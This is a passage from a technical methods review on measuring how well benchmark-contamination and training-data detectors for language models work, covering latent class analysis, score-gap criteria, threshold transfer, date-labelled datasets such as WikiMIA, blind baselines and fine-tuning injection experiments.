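With two detectors and two groups, there are as many equations as unknowns. Two solutions remain, because swapping "contaminated" and "clean" throughout fits the results equally well, but the tester can choose between them by assuming the detectors are better than chance.

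The equations multiply the two detectors' rates, which is valid only if their errors are independent once the true status is known. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies*, a study of cattle tests, explains that under this condition, one test's result should not change what we expect from the other if we already know whether the animal is infected.

The assumption of conditional independence often fails in medicine. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, different tests often work in similar ways, and severe cases may be easier to detect with all of them. Ignoring this dependence can bias estimates of how accurate the tests are and how common the disease is.

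Contamination detectors have both problems. Likelihood scores, completion tests and wording quizzes all depend largely on memorisation, and the number of times an item occurred in training corresponds to severity.

The method can go badly wrong. Suppose there are 100 old benchmarks, 60 of them contaminated, and 100 new ones, 20 of them contaminated. The model has memorised half of the contaminated benchmarks in each group. Two detectors each flag every memorised benchmark and nothing else, so both have a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 0%.

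| | Truth | Latent class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated share of old benchmarks | 60% | 30% |
| Contaminated share of new benchmarks | 20% | 10% |
| True positive rate of each detector | 50% | 100% |
| False positive rate of each detector | 0% | 0% |

The two detectors never disagree. If their errors were independent, perfect agreement could only mean that both were always right, so the analysis rates both as perfectly accurate. In effect, it treats memorisation as contamination. A third detector that correctly flagged all the contaminated benchmarks would tend to look worse than these two, because the analysis would count its extra flags as false alarms.

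The method also assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations. This assumption is likely to fail for old and new benchmarks, for the same reason that their contamination differs. An old benchmark has had more time to spread across the web, so a model is more likely to have seen it many times, and detectors are then more likely to catch the contamination.

Choosing two groups with similar levels of contamination would avoid this, but the method needs the levels to differ. *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test* reports on a study of a parasitic disease in African livestock. The researchers had planned to treat slaughtered and live animals as separate populations, but the disease was about equally common in both, so they had to combine them and rely more on prior assumptions about the tests' accuracy.

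Researchers can allow for dependence between tests' errors by adding terms for it to the model. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* did this for four tests of a bacterial disease in sheep and goats. It allowed errors to be correlated between two antibody tests, because both measure the same biological process, and between two tests that detect the bacterium itself. It still assumed that errors in the antibody tests were independent of errors in the other two.

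To test a detector on a closed model, auditors would need evidence that does not depend on what the model has memorised. They could get it by searching the training data, but they cannot do this for a closed model. Detectors that work from the model's outputs all tend to miss exposure that left no trace in those outputs, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

### Judging a method by the score gap

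Another approach is to check whether a method flags items on which the model does unusually well, as a good method should if contamination inflates scores. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, used this approach to compare four rules for matching benchmark items to training data. They had access to the training data of the models they tested, Llama 1 and Pythia, but this did not settle which partial matches should count as contamination.

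They calculated an "estimated performance gain" for each rule, which is the model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the items the rule marks as clean. If a model gets 60% on the whole benchmark and 50% on the clean items, the estimated gain is 10 percentage points. They assumed that a rule with a larger gain gives a better account of contamination.

The best rule used only the longest stretch of text that an item shared with the training data. Across 13 benchmarks and seven models, Singh and colleagues found a statistically significant gain in 54 cases with this rule, against 33 to 37 with the other rules. For the largest Llama 1 model, the estimated gain was 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They conclude that developers had often underestimated the effect of contamination.

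The criterion is partly circular, because it assumes that contamination raises benchmark scores and then uses higher scores to decide what counts as contamination. If a rule correctly flags an item that the model saw but did not benefit from, the criterion counts it as a false positive. One GSM8K problem about assembling toys mentions "57 cars and 73 motorcycles", and the training data contained "cars and 73 motorcycles" with a different number of cars. This match gave the problem a contamination score of 0.115. The best cut-off by this criterion was about 0.12 for the two smaller Llama 1 models and 0.10 or 0.11 for the two larger ones, so the problem counts as contaminated for the larger models but clean for the smaller ones, even though all four drew on the same training corpus.

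A gap can also appear when there is no contamination. Suppose a model has seen none of the 1,000 questions in a mathematics benchmark and gets 80% of the 500 short ones right but only 40% of the 500 long ones. A rule that flags every short question as contaminated would give an estimated gain of 20 points, because the model scores 60% overall and 40% on the "clean" questions. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a search through unsuitable rules could favour those that flag easy items. They think such a rule is unlikely to keep working across different benchmarks. The consistent success of their longest-match rule counts in its favour.

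They also chose the cut-off for each model and benchmark that made the gain largest relative to its statistical error. This tends to exaggerate the reported gains, because chance differences help determine which cut-off is chosen. The results are correlations, as they acknowledge, and a direct test would require removing the matching text and retraining the models.

The circularity is worse for detectors that rely on the model's own outputs, the only detectors an outsider can use on a closed model. A model may give higher probabilities to items that are easy for it. A likelihood detector would then flag many of these items, and the model would score higher on flagged items than on the rest, whether or not it had seen them in training.

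The criterion is more reasonable if "contaminated" means that the score is inflated. Even then, it fails when almost all of a benchmark is contaminated, because too few clean items remain for comparison.

### Why thresholds may not carry over

Researchers who have labels for an open model can choose a threshold that gives few false positives on that model. The same threshold may not work on a closed model, because a detector score often means different things for different models and kinds of text.

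Perplexity is a likelihood score that is lower when a model predicts a text well, so low values suggest that the model has seen the text. Fu and colleagues calculated the average perplexity of seen and unseen texts on several open models.

| Model | Kind of text | Seen texts | Unseen texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | YouTube subtitles | 13.2 | 12.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | arXiv research papers | 7.9 | 8.0 |
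| Zephyr 7B | chatbot conversations | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| BioMistral-NLU 7B | medical text | 1.4 | 3.0 |

For BioMistral-NLU, a threshold of 2.2 lies halfway between the averages for seen and unseen text. On the other models, the average text would count as unseen at this threshold, even if it was in the training data. Zephyr's halfway point is about 5.8. At that threshold, the average medical text would count as seen by BioMistral-NLU whether or not the model trained on it. A threshold can fail even within one model. At a threshold of 10, the average research paper counts as seen by Pythia and the average set of subtitles as unseen, regardless of which texts Pythia trained on.

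Thresholds for black-box detectors have the same problem. Using the results from Samuel and colleagues, a tester who flagged every benchmark split on which a model scored above 50% in the wording quiz would flag all 13 splits for GPT-4, 9 for Claude 3 and 6 for Llama 3. GPT-4 may have seen more of the benchmarks, but it may also have been better at noticing when someone had replaced a natural word with an awkward synonym. Samuel and colleagues suspect that noticing these replacements inflated the quiz results for all three models. If GPT-4 was better at it, a threshold tuned on Llama 3 would produce too many false alarms on GPT-4.

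Some detectors also affect different models in different ways. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) examined one that puts unrelated text in front of an item and measures how much the model's uncertainty changes. The extra text had no effect on some models but made others unstable, so the change did not consistently reflect contamination. Zarzecki and colleagues found that the newer detector CoDeC was also inconsistent across specialised medical models.

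Some evidence suggests that thresholds can carry over from one model to another. Singh and colleagues found that their best thresholds varied much less between models on the same benchmark (standard deviation 0.02) than between benchmarks (0.1). But their thresholds apply to the share of an item's text that matches the training data, which has the same scale for every model, while token probabilities and quiz scores depend on the model itself.

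Adjusting the scale for each model does not solve the problem. An auditor could flag the 10% of items with the highest scores, but this would also flag 10% of a completely clean benchmark. To measure a threshold's false alarm rate on a closed model, the auditor needs comparable items that the model has not seen. The exception is a test that creates its own clean comparison, as an order test does by shuffling the benchmark.

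## Labels based on release dates

An auditor can get items that a closed model has not seen by collecting text written after its training cut-off, the date of the newest material in its training data. Text from well before the cut-off serves as the seen half of the test. These are proxy labels, because the date of a text stands in for whether the model has seen it. They are easy to obtain, since the auditor needs no training data and trains no models, and many published results for detectors depend on them.

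### WikiMIA

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, by Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), introduced the best-known dataset of this kind, WikiMIA, and the Min-K% detector. For the unseen half, they used Wikipedia event pages created after 1 January 2023. For the seen half, they used event pages from before 2017, because models such as LLaMA, GPT-NeoX and OPT came out after that year and trained on copies of Wikipedia. They removed pages with little prose, such as those titled "List of ...", which left 394 new events, and added 394 randomly chosen old ones.

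The dataset works for any model that was trained on Wikipedia and released between the two dates, and a script can update it with newer events. Across five open models, Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for perplexity, the next best method.

Other researchers soon adopted the method. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, found that developers had tested at least ten new detectors on WikiMIA or similar dated collections by September 2024. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes versions for Stack Exchange posts and Chinese patents, and *MIA-Tuner* (2024) moved the start of WikiMIA's unseen half to March 2024. *PDR* and *Gap-K%*, which both introduced detectors in January 2026, still report results on the original WikiMIA.

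### Old text is not always in the training data

Shi and colleagues call their labels accurate because an event that happened after training cannot be in the training data. This justifies only the "unseen" labels, but for the "seen" labels they assume that a model trained on Wikipedia saw the pages they picked. That assumption is reasonable for Wikipedia, although editors keep changing its pages and a model may have trained on a different version. It is much less reasonable for benchmarks, since Common Crawl held fewer than half of the items in each of the six benchmarks that Li, Guerin and Lin checked.

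Wrong labels of this kind lower a good detector's measured AUC towards chance. Suppose a detector has an AUC of 0.80 with correct labels, but the model trained on only 60% of the old texts. If the other 40% score like the new texts, the measured AUC will be 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.68.

Researchers have tried to make the "seen" labels more certain. For BookMIA, a benchmark for testing detectors on GPT-3, Shi and colleagues took the seen passages from 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised. These labels are more trustworthy, but memorised texts are also the easiest to detect. The AUC of 0.88 that Min-K% reached on BookMIA may therefore not apply to books that GPT-3 saw without memorising. *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this bias by taking seen abstracts from RedPajama, a public dataset, and testing models trained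 on it. An auditor cannot do the same for a closed model.

### Detecting the date instead of the contamination

Old and new texts also differ in topics, names and style, so a detector can tell them apart without detecting whether the model was trained on them.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested how well these differences alone separate seen from unseen texts in eight published datasets, without querying any of the models under test. Their simplest method for WikiMIA extracted the dates in each text and marked the text as seen if the latest date was before 2023. At a false positive rate of 5%, this rule identified 52.3% of the seen texts, compared with 43.2% for the best published detector, Min-K%++. A classifier that used only the words in a text, trained on 80% of the dataset and tested on the rest, identified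 94.7% at the same false positive rate.

The table shows their results for the seven text datasets. The blind method also did better on the eighth, which pairs images with captions.

| Dataset | Seen half | Unseen half | Measure | Best published detector | No model queried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | event pages before 2017 | event pages from 2023 | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | memorised books | books from 2023 | AUC | 0.88 | 0.91 |
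| Temporal Wiki | articles before March 2020 | articles from August 2023 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | papers before July 2020 | papers from August 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all dates | papers before March 2023 | papers from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month each | papers from February 2023 | papers from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
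| Project Gutenberg | books added before February 2019 | books added later | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Some of these margins are tiny, and the trained classifiers learned from labeled examples, an advantage many detectors lack. But the date rule for WikiMIA needed no training, and even a tie would undermine the case for a detector. A detector is useful only if it extracts information from the model, and a score that someone can match without the model is no evidence that it does.

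The differences between seen and unseen texts can be trivial. For the arXiv papers of all dates, Das and colleagues marked a paper as seen if it cited nothing from 2022 or later, which caught 10.6% of the seen papers with no false alarms. Both halves of the Gutenberg dataset were limited to books first published between 1850 and 1910, which was meant to prevent such shortcuts. However, Project Gutenberg had changed the preface it adds to each book, including the ending of a web link from ".htm" to ".html". When Das and colleagues ignored the formatting and used only the text of the books, they still caught 16.6% of the seen ones, close to the best detector's 18.8%.

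Blind baselines show only that a detector could succeed by responding to dates. More direct evidence comes from *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026), which reran several detectors on WikiMIA after deleting the years from the texts. The AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.59 for Min-K%++, from 0.73 to 0.63 for Min-K%, and from 0.96 to 0.84 for the paper's own detector. Dates could still contribute to that 0.84, because the names and topics of recent events stayed in the texts.

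### When both halves come from the same period

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, isolated the effect of dates by changing only the unseen half of a test. They used Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, a public dataset with a held-out test set. In one comparison, both halves were Wikipedia articles from the Pile. In the other, they replaced the unseen half with articles created from August 2023 onwards. The table gives AUCs for the largest Pythia model.

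| Detector | Unseen articles from the same period | Unseen articles from August 2023 on |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Min-K% | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Log-probability compared with a second model's | 0.58 | 0.80 |

The AUC also generally rose as the gap between the dates widened. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) likewise concludes that Min-K% distinguishes texts by the period they come from rather than by whether the model saw them in training.

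Other tests on random splits gave similar results. Meeus and colleagues ran eleven detectors on six parts of the Pile, using a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, and every AUC was between 0.47 and 0.54. In Fu and colleagues' tests of Pythia and OLMo 2, another open model, the average AUC on pre-training data ranged from 0.49 to 0.53, depending on the kind of text. When they deliberately took the seen and unseen items from different kinds of text, the AUC was high if the seen items came from the more predictable kind and low if they came from the less predictable one. *CheckMIABench* (2026) built new splits for two families of open models, used blind baselines to check that the halves were alike, and again found that common detectors had limited success.

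Contamination may still be detectable despite these results. A model is typically trained on a given document about once during pre-training, but a popular benchmark may occur many times, and *Hubble* showed that repeated items are much easier to detect. Material from later training can also be easier to detect. Fu and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.99 on one medical dataset used for fine-tuning.

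Another reason for the low scores is that "unseen" documents often share text with seen ones. On average, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in the Pile's unseen Wikipedia articles also occurred in the training data, compared with 13.9% for articles from August 2023 onwards. When Duan and colleagues kept only unseen texts with an overlap of at most 20%, the AUC of Min-K% on medical papers rose from 0.51 to 0.79. But the filter selects unusual texts, so it creates a new distribution shift. When Meeus and colleagues tested a dataset filtered this way, a classifier with no access to the model reached an AUC of 0.78 on medical papers.

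### The case for using dates anyway

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) accept that datasets labeled by release date have this fault, but use them because few other datasets work for OpenAI's closed models. Duan and colleagues add that separating seen texts from later ones is a realistic task with practical uses.

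This argument works well for the unseen half, because few public texts are as certain to be unseen as those written after training. Some datasets make this even more certain. For example, the Chinese patent collection PatentMIA selects unseen patents by priority date, which is normally the date of the first application. According to *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (2025), a priority date after a model's release guarantees that the patent's text was not in the model's pre-training data.

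The argument is weaker for measuring how well a detector finds contamination. An auditor usually knows when a benchmark came out, so a detector that only distinguishes old text from new adds no information. It would also flag old benchmarks that the model never trained on.

Dated material is therefore more useful for measuring false positives. If a detector flags 8% of texts from after the cut-off, its false positive rate on recent text is 8%. The rate on older unseen text is probably higher, because the training data covers older names and topics better.

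### Measuring and reducing the shift

The basic check is a text-only classifier like the one Das and colleagues used. Meeus and colleagues trained a random forest classifier on how often common words occurred in each text, using 80% of each dataset for training and the rest for testing. The average AUC over five runs was 0.99 for WikiMIA, 0.94 for BookMIA and 0.69 for a collection of full arXiv papers. It was still about 0.60 for Liu and colleagues' abstracts, which rarely contain dates. The most informative words in those abstracts included "training" and "github", which suggests that research topics had changed.

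A text-only AUC near 0.5 is reassuring but not conclusive, because a better classifier might find differences that word counts miss. If the AUC is high, the test is hard to fix. The tester could require the detector to beat the text-only classifier, but an AUC of 0.99 leaves almost no room for improvement, and a detector that did beat it might just be better at dating texts.

A tester can reduce the shift by choosing texts from just before and just after the cut-off. Meeus and colleagues did this for OpenLLaMA, an open model trained on RedPajama, by comparing arXiv papers from February and March 2023. The text-only AUC fell from 0.69 to 0.53, and the detectors performed close to chance. The two months' papers still differed somewhat. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Das and colleagues found that the March papers were about 25 times as likely as the February papers to contain either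 "GPT-4" or a phrase marking submissions to one conference.

Narrow windows are harder to use on closed models, whose cut-offs are often vague or differ between datasets. They also require a source that publishes a lot every month, such as arXiv. A text from the last weeks before the cut-off has had little time to spread or to reach the developer's collection, so narrowing the window makes the "seen" label less certain.

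Another approach is to use older and newer texts on the same subjects. Hallinan and colleagues built WikiMIA-2024 Hard from two versions of the same Wikipedia summaries, one from the end of 2016 and one from 2024 or later. They required the versions to differ noticeably in wording but by no more than 20% in length. Their black-box detector gives a model the first half of a text, samples many continuations and measures how much of the real second half they reproduce.

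| Model | AUC with different articles (WikiMIA-24) | AUC with two versions of the same article |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.73 | 0.55 |

Much of the apparent success disappears once the subjects match. But the lower figures may not reflect the detector's true accuracy either. These models have cut-offs in late 2023, so they may have trained on a 2023 version of an article rather than the 2016 one. The 2023 version could easily be closer to the "unseen" text than to the "seen" one. The labels would then be wrong, which would push the AUC towards 0.5 or even below it.

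### Newer dated datasets

Datasets labeled by date also become unusable over time. Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, point out that companies withdraw old models and replace them with ones trained on newer data. When they ran their experiments, the oldest Gemini model still available had a training cut-off of June 2024, three months after the unseen half of WikiMIA-24 begins. They therefore built WikiMIA-25, whose seen half covers events from 2015 and 2016 and whose unseen half covers events from March to September 2025. That unseen half is already too old for models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, whose training data includes material from the summer of 2026.

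Yi and Li tested a black-box detector, SimMIA, on 240 excerpts of 32 words each. The better of its two versions had an AUC of 0.90 on GPT-5, 0.87 on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.77 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These scores are high for closed models, but Yi and Li compared SimMIA only with other detectors, not with a text-only classifier.

The results on Pythia suggest that dates contributed to these scores. Pythia's training data ends in 2020, so events from 2023 and 2025 are equally unseen. Yet from WikiMIA to WikiMIA-25, the AUC on 32-word excerpts rose from 0.70 to 0.77 for Min-K% and from 0.70 to 0.85 for SimMIA. The seen events also differ between the datasets, but the most likely cause is that the gap between the dates of seen and unseen events grew from six years to more than eight.

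SimMIA may be especially sensitive to dates because it places seven texts known to be unseen in front of each item and measures how they change the model's predictions of the next word. In WikiMIA-25, those seven texts describe events from 2025. They could make text about other 2025 events easier to predict, even for a model that had seen neither half of the test.

Yi and Li also tested SimMIA on MIMIR, which Duan and colleagues built from the Pile's own training and test sets. Using MIMIR should have removed the effect of dates, but Yi and Li chose the version that keeps only the unseen texts that overlap little with the training set. The table compares their results for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with the text-only AUCs that Meeus and colleagues measured on the same version.

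| Part of the Pile | Text-only classifier | SimMIA |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Wikipedia | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| arXiv | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Medical papers | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| GitHub | 0.86 | 0.84 |

SimMIA generally did best where the text-only classifier did best, so its results on MIMIR do not show whether it detects training or differences between the texts.

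Dates cause similar problems when researchers compare benchmark scores instead of detector scores. *Test of Time* (2025) turned dated entries from Wikipedia's archive of current events into multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o mini scored 7.6 percentage points lower on events after its cut-off than on earlier ones, and GPT-4 scored 1.0 point lower. After another model reworded the questions, leaving the options and answers unchanged, GPT-4o mini's drop shrank to 5.0 points and GPT-4 scored 2.8 points higher on the newer events. The smaller drop could mean that the models had memorised the original wording of the older entries. But memorisation does not explain why GPT-4 did better on events after its cut-off, which suggests that the old and new questions also differed in difficulty.

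### Using dated material on a closed model

An auditor who has nothing better can still learn something from dated material by taking these steps.

1. Fix the exact model version and turn off web access. Collect new items that first became public after that version's release, which is safer than relying on a vague cut-off.
2. Take the old and new items from a single source with a stable format. Remove dates, headers and links, and keep the gap between the halves as short as possible.
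3. Look for separate evidence that the model trained on the old items. Without it, call the halves "older" and "newer" instead of "seen" and "unseen".
4. Train a text-only classifier on part of the material and test it on the rest. Report its AUC and its true positive rate at a low false positive rate beside the detector's.
5. Run the detector on an open model that is too old to have seen either half. Pythia, for example, could not have seen texts from 2022 or 2026, so any difference it shows between them must come from the texts themselves.
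6. Set the threshold on some of the new items and measure the false positive rate on the others. Report it as the rate for recent text only.

The test has failed if the text-only classifier does about as well as the detector, or if the detector also separates the halves on the older model. Other warning signs are an AUC that rises as the gap in dates widens or falls sharply after the auditor removes the years. If the detector and the text-only classifier both score near 0.5, the result is inconclusive, because the detector may have missed real exposure or the model may never have trained on the older items.

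## Labels made by fine-tuning a model on the test set

Labels based on dates involve guessing what the model saw and comparing items of different ages. A tester can avoid both by training a model on some randomly chosen benchmark items and holding back others. With this procedure, called injection, the tester knows which items the extra training included. But the labels apply only to the tester's copy of the model, not the public version.

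### How injection works

1. Choose a model that you can train and a benchmark that it probably has not seen, such as one released after its training cut-off.
2. Split the benchmark's items at random into an injected half and a held-out half.
3. Train the model further on the injected half, often mixed with other text. Most studies do this by fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on a finished model.
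4. Train a second copy of the original model in the same way, but without the injected items. This is the matched run.
5. Run the detector on both halves with both models.

Random splitting removes most of the differences that spoil dated datasets. When Shihab and colleagues split single collections of text at random, a text-only classifier had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.54, compared with 0.95 when the seen and unseen texts came from different collections.

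*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) illustrates why a tester needs both halves of the test set, injected and held-out, and both training runs, contaminated and clean. It reports benchmark scores for an open model, Olmo-3-7B, after training on exact copies of some items and after training on clean data. Before either run, the model scored 49.9% on the injected items and 49.8% on the held-out ones.

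| | Injected items | Held-out items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run trained on exact copies | 71.1% | 55.5% | 15.6 points |
| Run trained on clean data | 56.3% | 57.4% | −1.1 points |

Someone who compared the contaminated run only with the original model would credit the injected items with a rise of 21.2 points. But the clean run also rose by 6.4 points on these items without training on them. A paired contrast removes this general effect of training, along with any difference in difficulty between the halves:

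paired contrast = (injected − held-out, contaminated run) − (injected − held-out, matched run)

In this case it is 15.6 − (−1.1), or 16.7 points. The same calculation works with a detector's scores in place of benchmark scores.

### What the tester has to choose

The tester first decides what to inject, and each option imitates a different kind of leak.

- Questions only: the benchmark's questions are public, but its answer key is private.
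- Questions with the answer key: the whole benchmark file is in the training data.
- Answers only: the answers or explanations appear without the questions.
- Paraphrases: the training data contains only reworded versions of the questions.
- Worked solutions: the original questions appear with step-by-step reasoning in place of the short answers, as in much of the data that developers use for fine-tuning.

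The tester also decides how strong the exposure will be by choosing the number of copies of each item, the number of epochs (passes through the training data), the learning rate (how much the model changes at each step) and the amount of other text. The stage of training also affects detection. According to *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, existing detectors perform about as well as guessing when the contamination happens during reinforcement learning.

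How a tester fine-tunes the model can decide whether a detector appears to work. In *No Memorization, No Detection*, Sela (2026) injected three benchmarks into small models (70 to 410 million parameters) to test CDD, a detector that samples a model's answers repeatedly and treats very similar answers as a sign of contamination. In most conditions CDD did no better than chance, although simpler methods could detect the contamination. Its success depended on whether fine-tuning had made the model memorise items word for word. A tester could therefore have reported that CDD works or that it fails, depending on how heavily they trained the model.

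A tester must also choose what share of the benchmark to inject, and can vary that share in two ways. The tester can train a model on part of the benchmark, such as half, or train a model once and then assemble test sets with different proportions of injected and held-out items. The second method takes much less compute because it needs only one trained model. Shihab and colleagues point out that it measures how well a detector works when a given share of the test items has been seen, but not how a larger leak would change the model.

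### Whether detectors track the amount of contamination

*Data Contamination Quiz* used fine-tuning to test its wording quiz. It took 1,000 items from each of two datasets released in 2023, MeetingBank (meeting summaries) and AuTexTification (recognising machine-written text). Judging by their training cut-offs, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had not been trained on either dataset.

The researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-3.5 on each dataset through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for three epochs with the default settings. For the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, they used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They added no instructions to the items, to imitate the exposure a model gets in pre-training.

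They then gave each model three quizzes of 100 items. All, half or none of a quiz's items came from the injected 1,000, and the rest came from elsewhere in the same dataset. Each question offered the original text, three reworded versions and "none of the provided options". The table shows how often the models picked the original. For the mixed quiz, the separate figures for injected and held-out items follow from the recall and precision that the paper reports.

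| Model and dataset | 100 injected items | 50 injected and 50 held-out items | 100 held-out items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MeetingBank | 87 | 49 (44 injected, 5 held-out) | 3 |
| GPT-3.5, AuTexTification | 70 | 48 (35 injected, 13 held-out) | 5 |
| Llama 2, MeetingBank | 85 | 48 (42 injected, 6 held-out) | 2 |
| Llama 2, AuTexTification | 74 | 47 (37 injected, 10 held-out) | 2 |

The totals follow the true amount of contamination quite well, especially in the mixed quizzes, where all four are within three points of 50%. But this is partly luck, because opposite errors can cancel out. For GPT-3.5 on AuTexTification, the quiz missed 15 injected items and wrongly counted 13 held-out ones, so the total was nearly right. The fully contaminated quiz had no held-out items to offset the misses, and the same model's result was 30 points too low.

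The false positive rate is also uncertain. It was 2 to 5% in the quizzes with only held-out items, but 10 to 26% among the held-out items in the mixed quizzes. The second range may be unreliable, because the paper also reports a precision of 70 to 87% for the quizzes in which every item was contaminated. Precision is the share of flagged items that are contaminated, so it should have been 100% for those quizzes. Low false positive rates are also partly due to the quiz design, because models prefer some answer positions and the researchers placed the original text in positions that the model rarely chose.

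A text completion test, run on the same contaminated models, detected at most 1% of the items, far fewer than the quiz did. Because the models were known to have been trained on these items, the completion test must have missed nearly all of them. On an ordinary closed model, where nobody has such labels, the same gap could have meant that the quiz was raising false alarms.

Samuel and colleagues set a harder test by varying how much of each benchmark the model trained on. They fine-tuned the same version of Llama 2 on parts of six benchmarks for three epochs. They kept the questions but replaced the answers with worked solutions written by Llama 2. They also put four neighbouring items into each training example so that the model would see some of the published order.

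They concluded that none of their five detectors consistently followed the share injected. The table gives the results for two of the detectors before and after fine-tuning.

| Benchmark split | Share injected | Wording quiz | Min-K%, as printed | Fall in Min-K% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Hard | 100% | 33% → 38% | 8.40 → 4.47 | 3.93 |
| MMLU test | 100% | 29% → 33% | 7.40 → 5.46 | 1.94 |
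| ARC training | 50% | 27% → 29% | 7.72 → 5.94 | 1.78 |
| DROP training | 50% | 29% → 29% | 6.04 → 4.28 | 1.76 |
| GSM8K training | 25% | 60% → 37% | 7.87 → 6.12 | 1.75 |
| HumanEval | 25% | 75% → 76% | 6.88 → 5.16 | 1.72 |
| ARC test | 0% | 25% → 31% | 7.72 → 5.99 | 1.73 |
| GSM8K test | 0% | 62% → 57% | 7.88 → 6.23 | 1.65 |
| DROP test | 0% | 38% → 33% | 5.50 → 4.07 | 1.43 |

The wording quiz failed. Its largest change was a 23-point drop on a split that the model had partly trained on. Scores on the other black-box quiz, which asks for the next item in the published file, rose most on the ARC test split (from 21% to 36%), where the researchers had injected nothing. The order test did no better, as its p-value for Big Bench Hard rose from 0.00 to 0.10 after the model had trained on the entire benchmark, weakening the evidence of contamination.

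The Min-K% log-probabilities in Samuel and colleagues' paper are almost certainly printed without their minus signs. The printed values all fell after fine-tuning, which surprised Samuel and colleagues because they took it to mean that the text had become less probable. With the signs restored, the value for MMLU rose from −7.40 to −5.46, which means that the typical probability of its least likely tokens rose from about 1 in 1,600 to about 1 in 235. The text became more probable, as one would expect after training on it.

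Read this way, the Min-K% results show a slight trend. The average fall was 1.6 for splits with nothing injected, 1.7 at 25%, 1.8 at 50% and 2.9 at 100%. But the last figure depends heavily on Big Bench Hard, and most of the fall also appeared in the untouched splits. In the three benchmarks with both an untouched and a partly injected split, the partly injected one fell only 0.05 to 0.33 further. Differences that small could easily be due to chance, since each average covers 100 items whose scores vary by about 1 to 2. A threshold set on the original model could therefore flag the untouched splits too.

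It is unclear why the untouched splits changed so much. Fine-tuning may have made all text of this kind more predictable, or only text from the same benchmark. A matched run on similar questions from other sources would have helped separate these explanations, but the study did not include one.

### Detection rates for inflated scores

Injection can also test detectors that look for score inflation. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) defines contamination as a benchmark score higher than the model's performance on comparable questions would justify. Its detector, also called ConStat, compares a model's score on the benchmark with its score on a reference benchmark, which may consist of reworded or newly generated questions. Because the reference may be easier or harder, ConStat uses about 20 other models to estimate the benchmark score that normally goes with a given reference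 score. In the paper's example, a model that scores 60% on the reference benchmark would be expected to score 37% on the original. It scores 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points.

Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned 70 models from Llama 2 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2. The training data for each included half of GSM8K, ARC, HellaSwag or MMLU, and they measured the real inflation as the difference in score between that half and the other. They discarded nine models whose training had ended badly. Of the 61 that remained, 46 had been trained on the original items and 15 on reworded ones.

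| Detector | Detected with reworded questions (46 models) | Detected with new questions (61 models) |
|---|---|---|
| ConStat | 89.1% | 98.4% |
| Best other detector | 84.8% | 70.5% |
| Only other detector usable without clean items | 21.7% | 16.4% |

The column headings describe how ConStat worked. The other detectors look for traces of the items themselves and use no reference benchmark. For most of them, the researchers set the thresholds with the held-out half, an advantage an outside auditor would lack. ConStat still beat the best of them, narrowly in the first column (41 models to 39) and by much more in the second (60 to 43).

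These are all true positive rates, because all 61 models had trained on benchmark items in some form. Dekoninck and colleagues checked for false positives using simulated models, each represented by numbers for its ability. Matched models fine-tuned on other material would have tested for false positives more directly.

The detailed results for GSM8K also show how much the word "contaminated" can cover. All figures in this table are percentage points of inflation.

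| Model and training | Real inflation | ConStat's estimate from reworded questions | ConStat's estimate from new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, default settings | 79.4 | 40.4 | 82.8 |
| Llama 2, default settings, reworded items | 50.4 | −6.8 | 55.7 |
| Llama 2, one epoch | 7.9 | 5.4 | 11.9 |
| Llama 2, one epoch, mixed with other instruction data | 50.7 | 32.4 | 57.0 |
| Phi-2, default settings | 36.0 | 15.0 | 41.5 |
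| Phi-2, one epoch | 9.0 | 3.9 | 10.3 |
| Phi-2, low learning rate | 6.5 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

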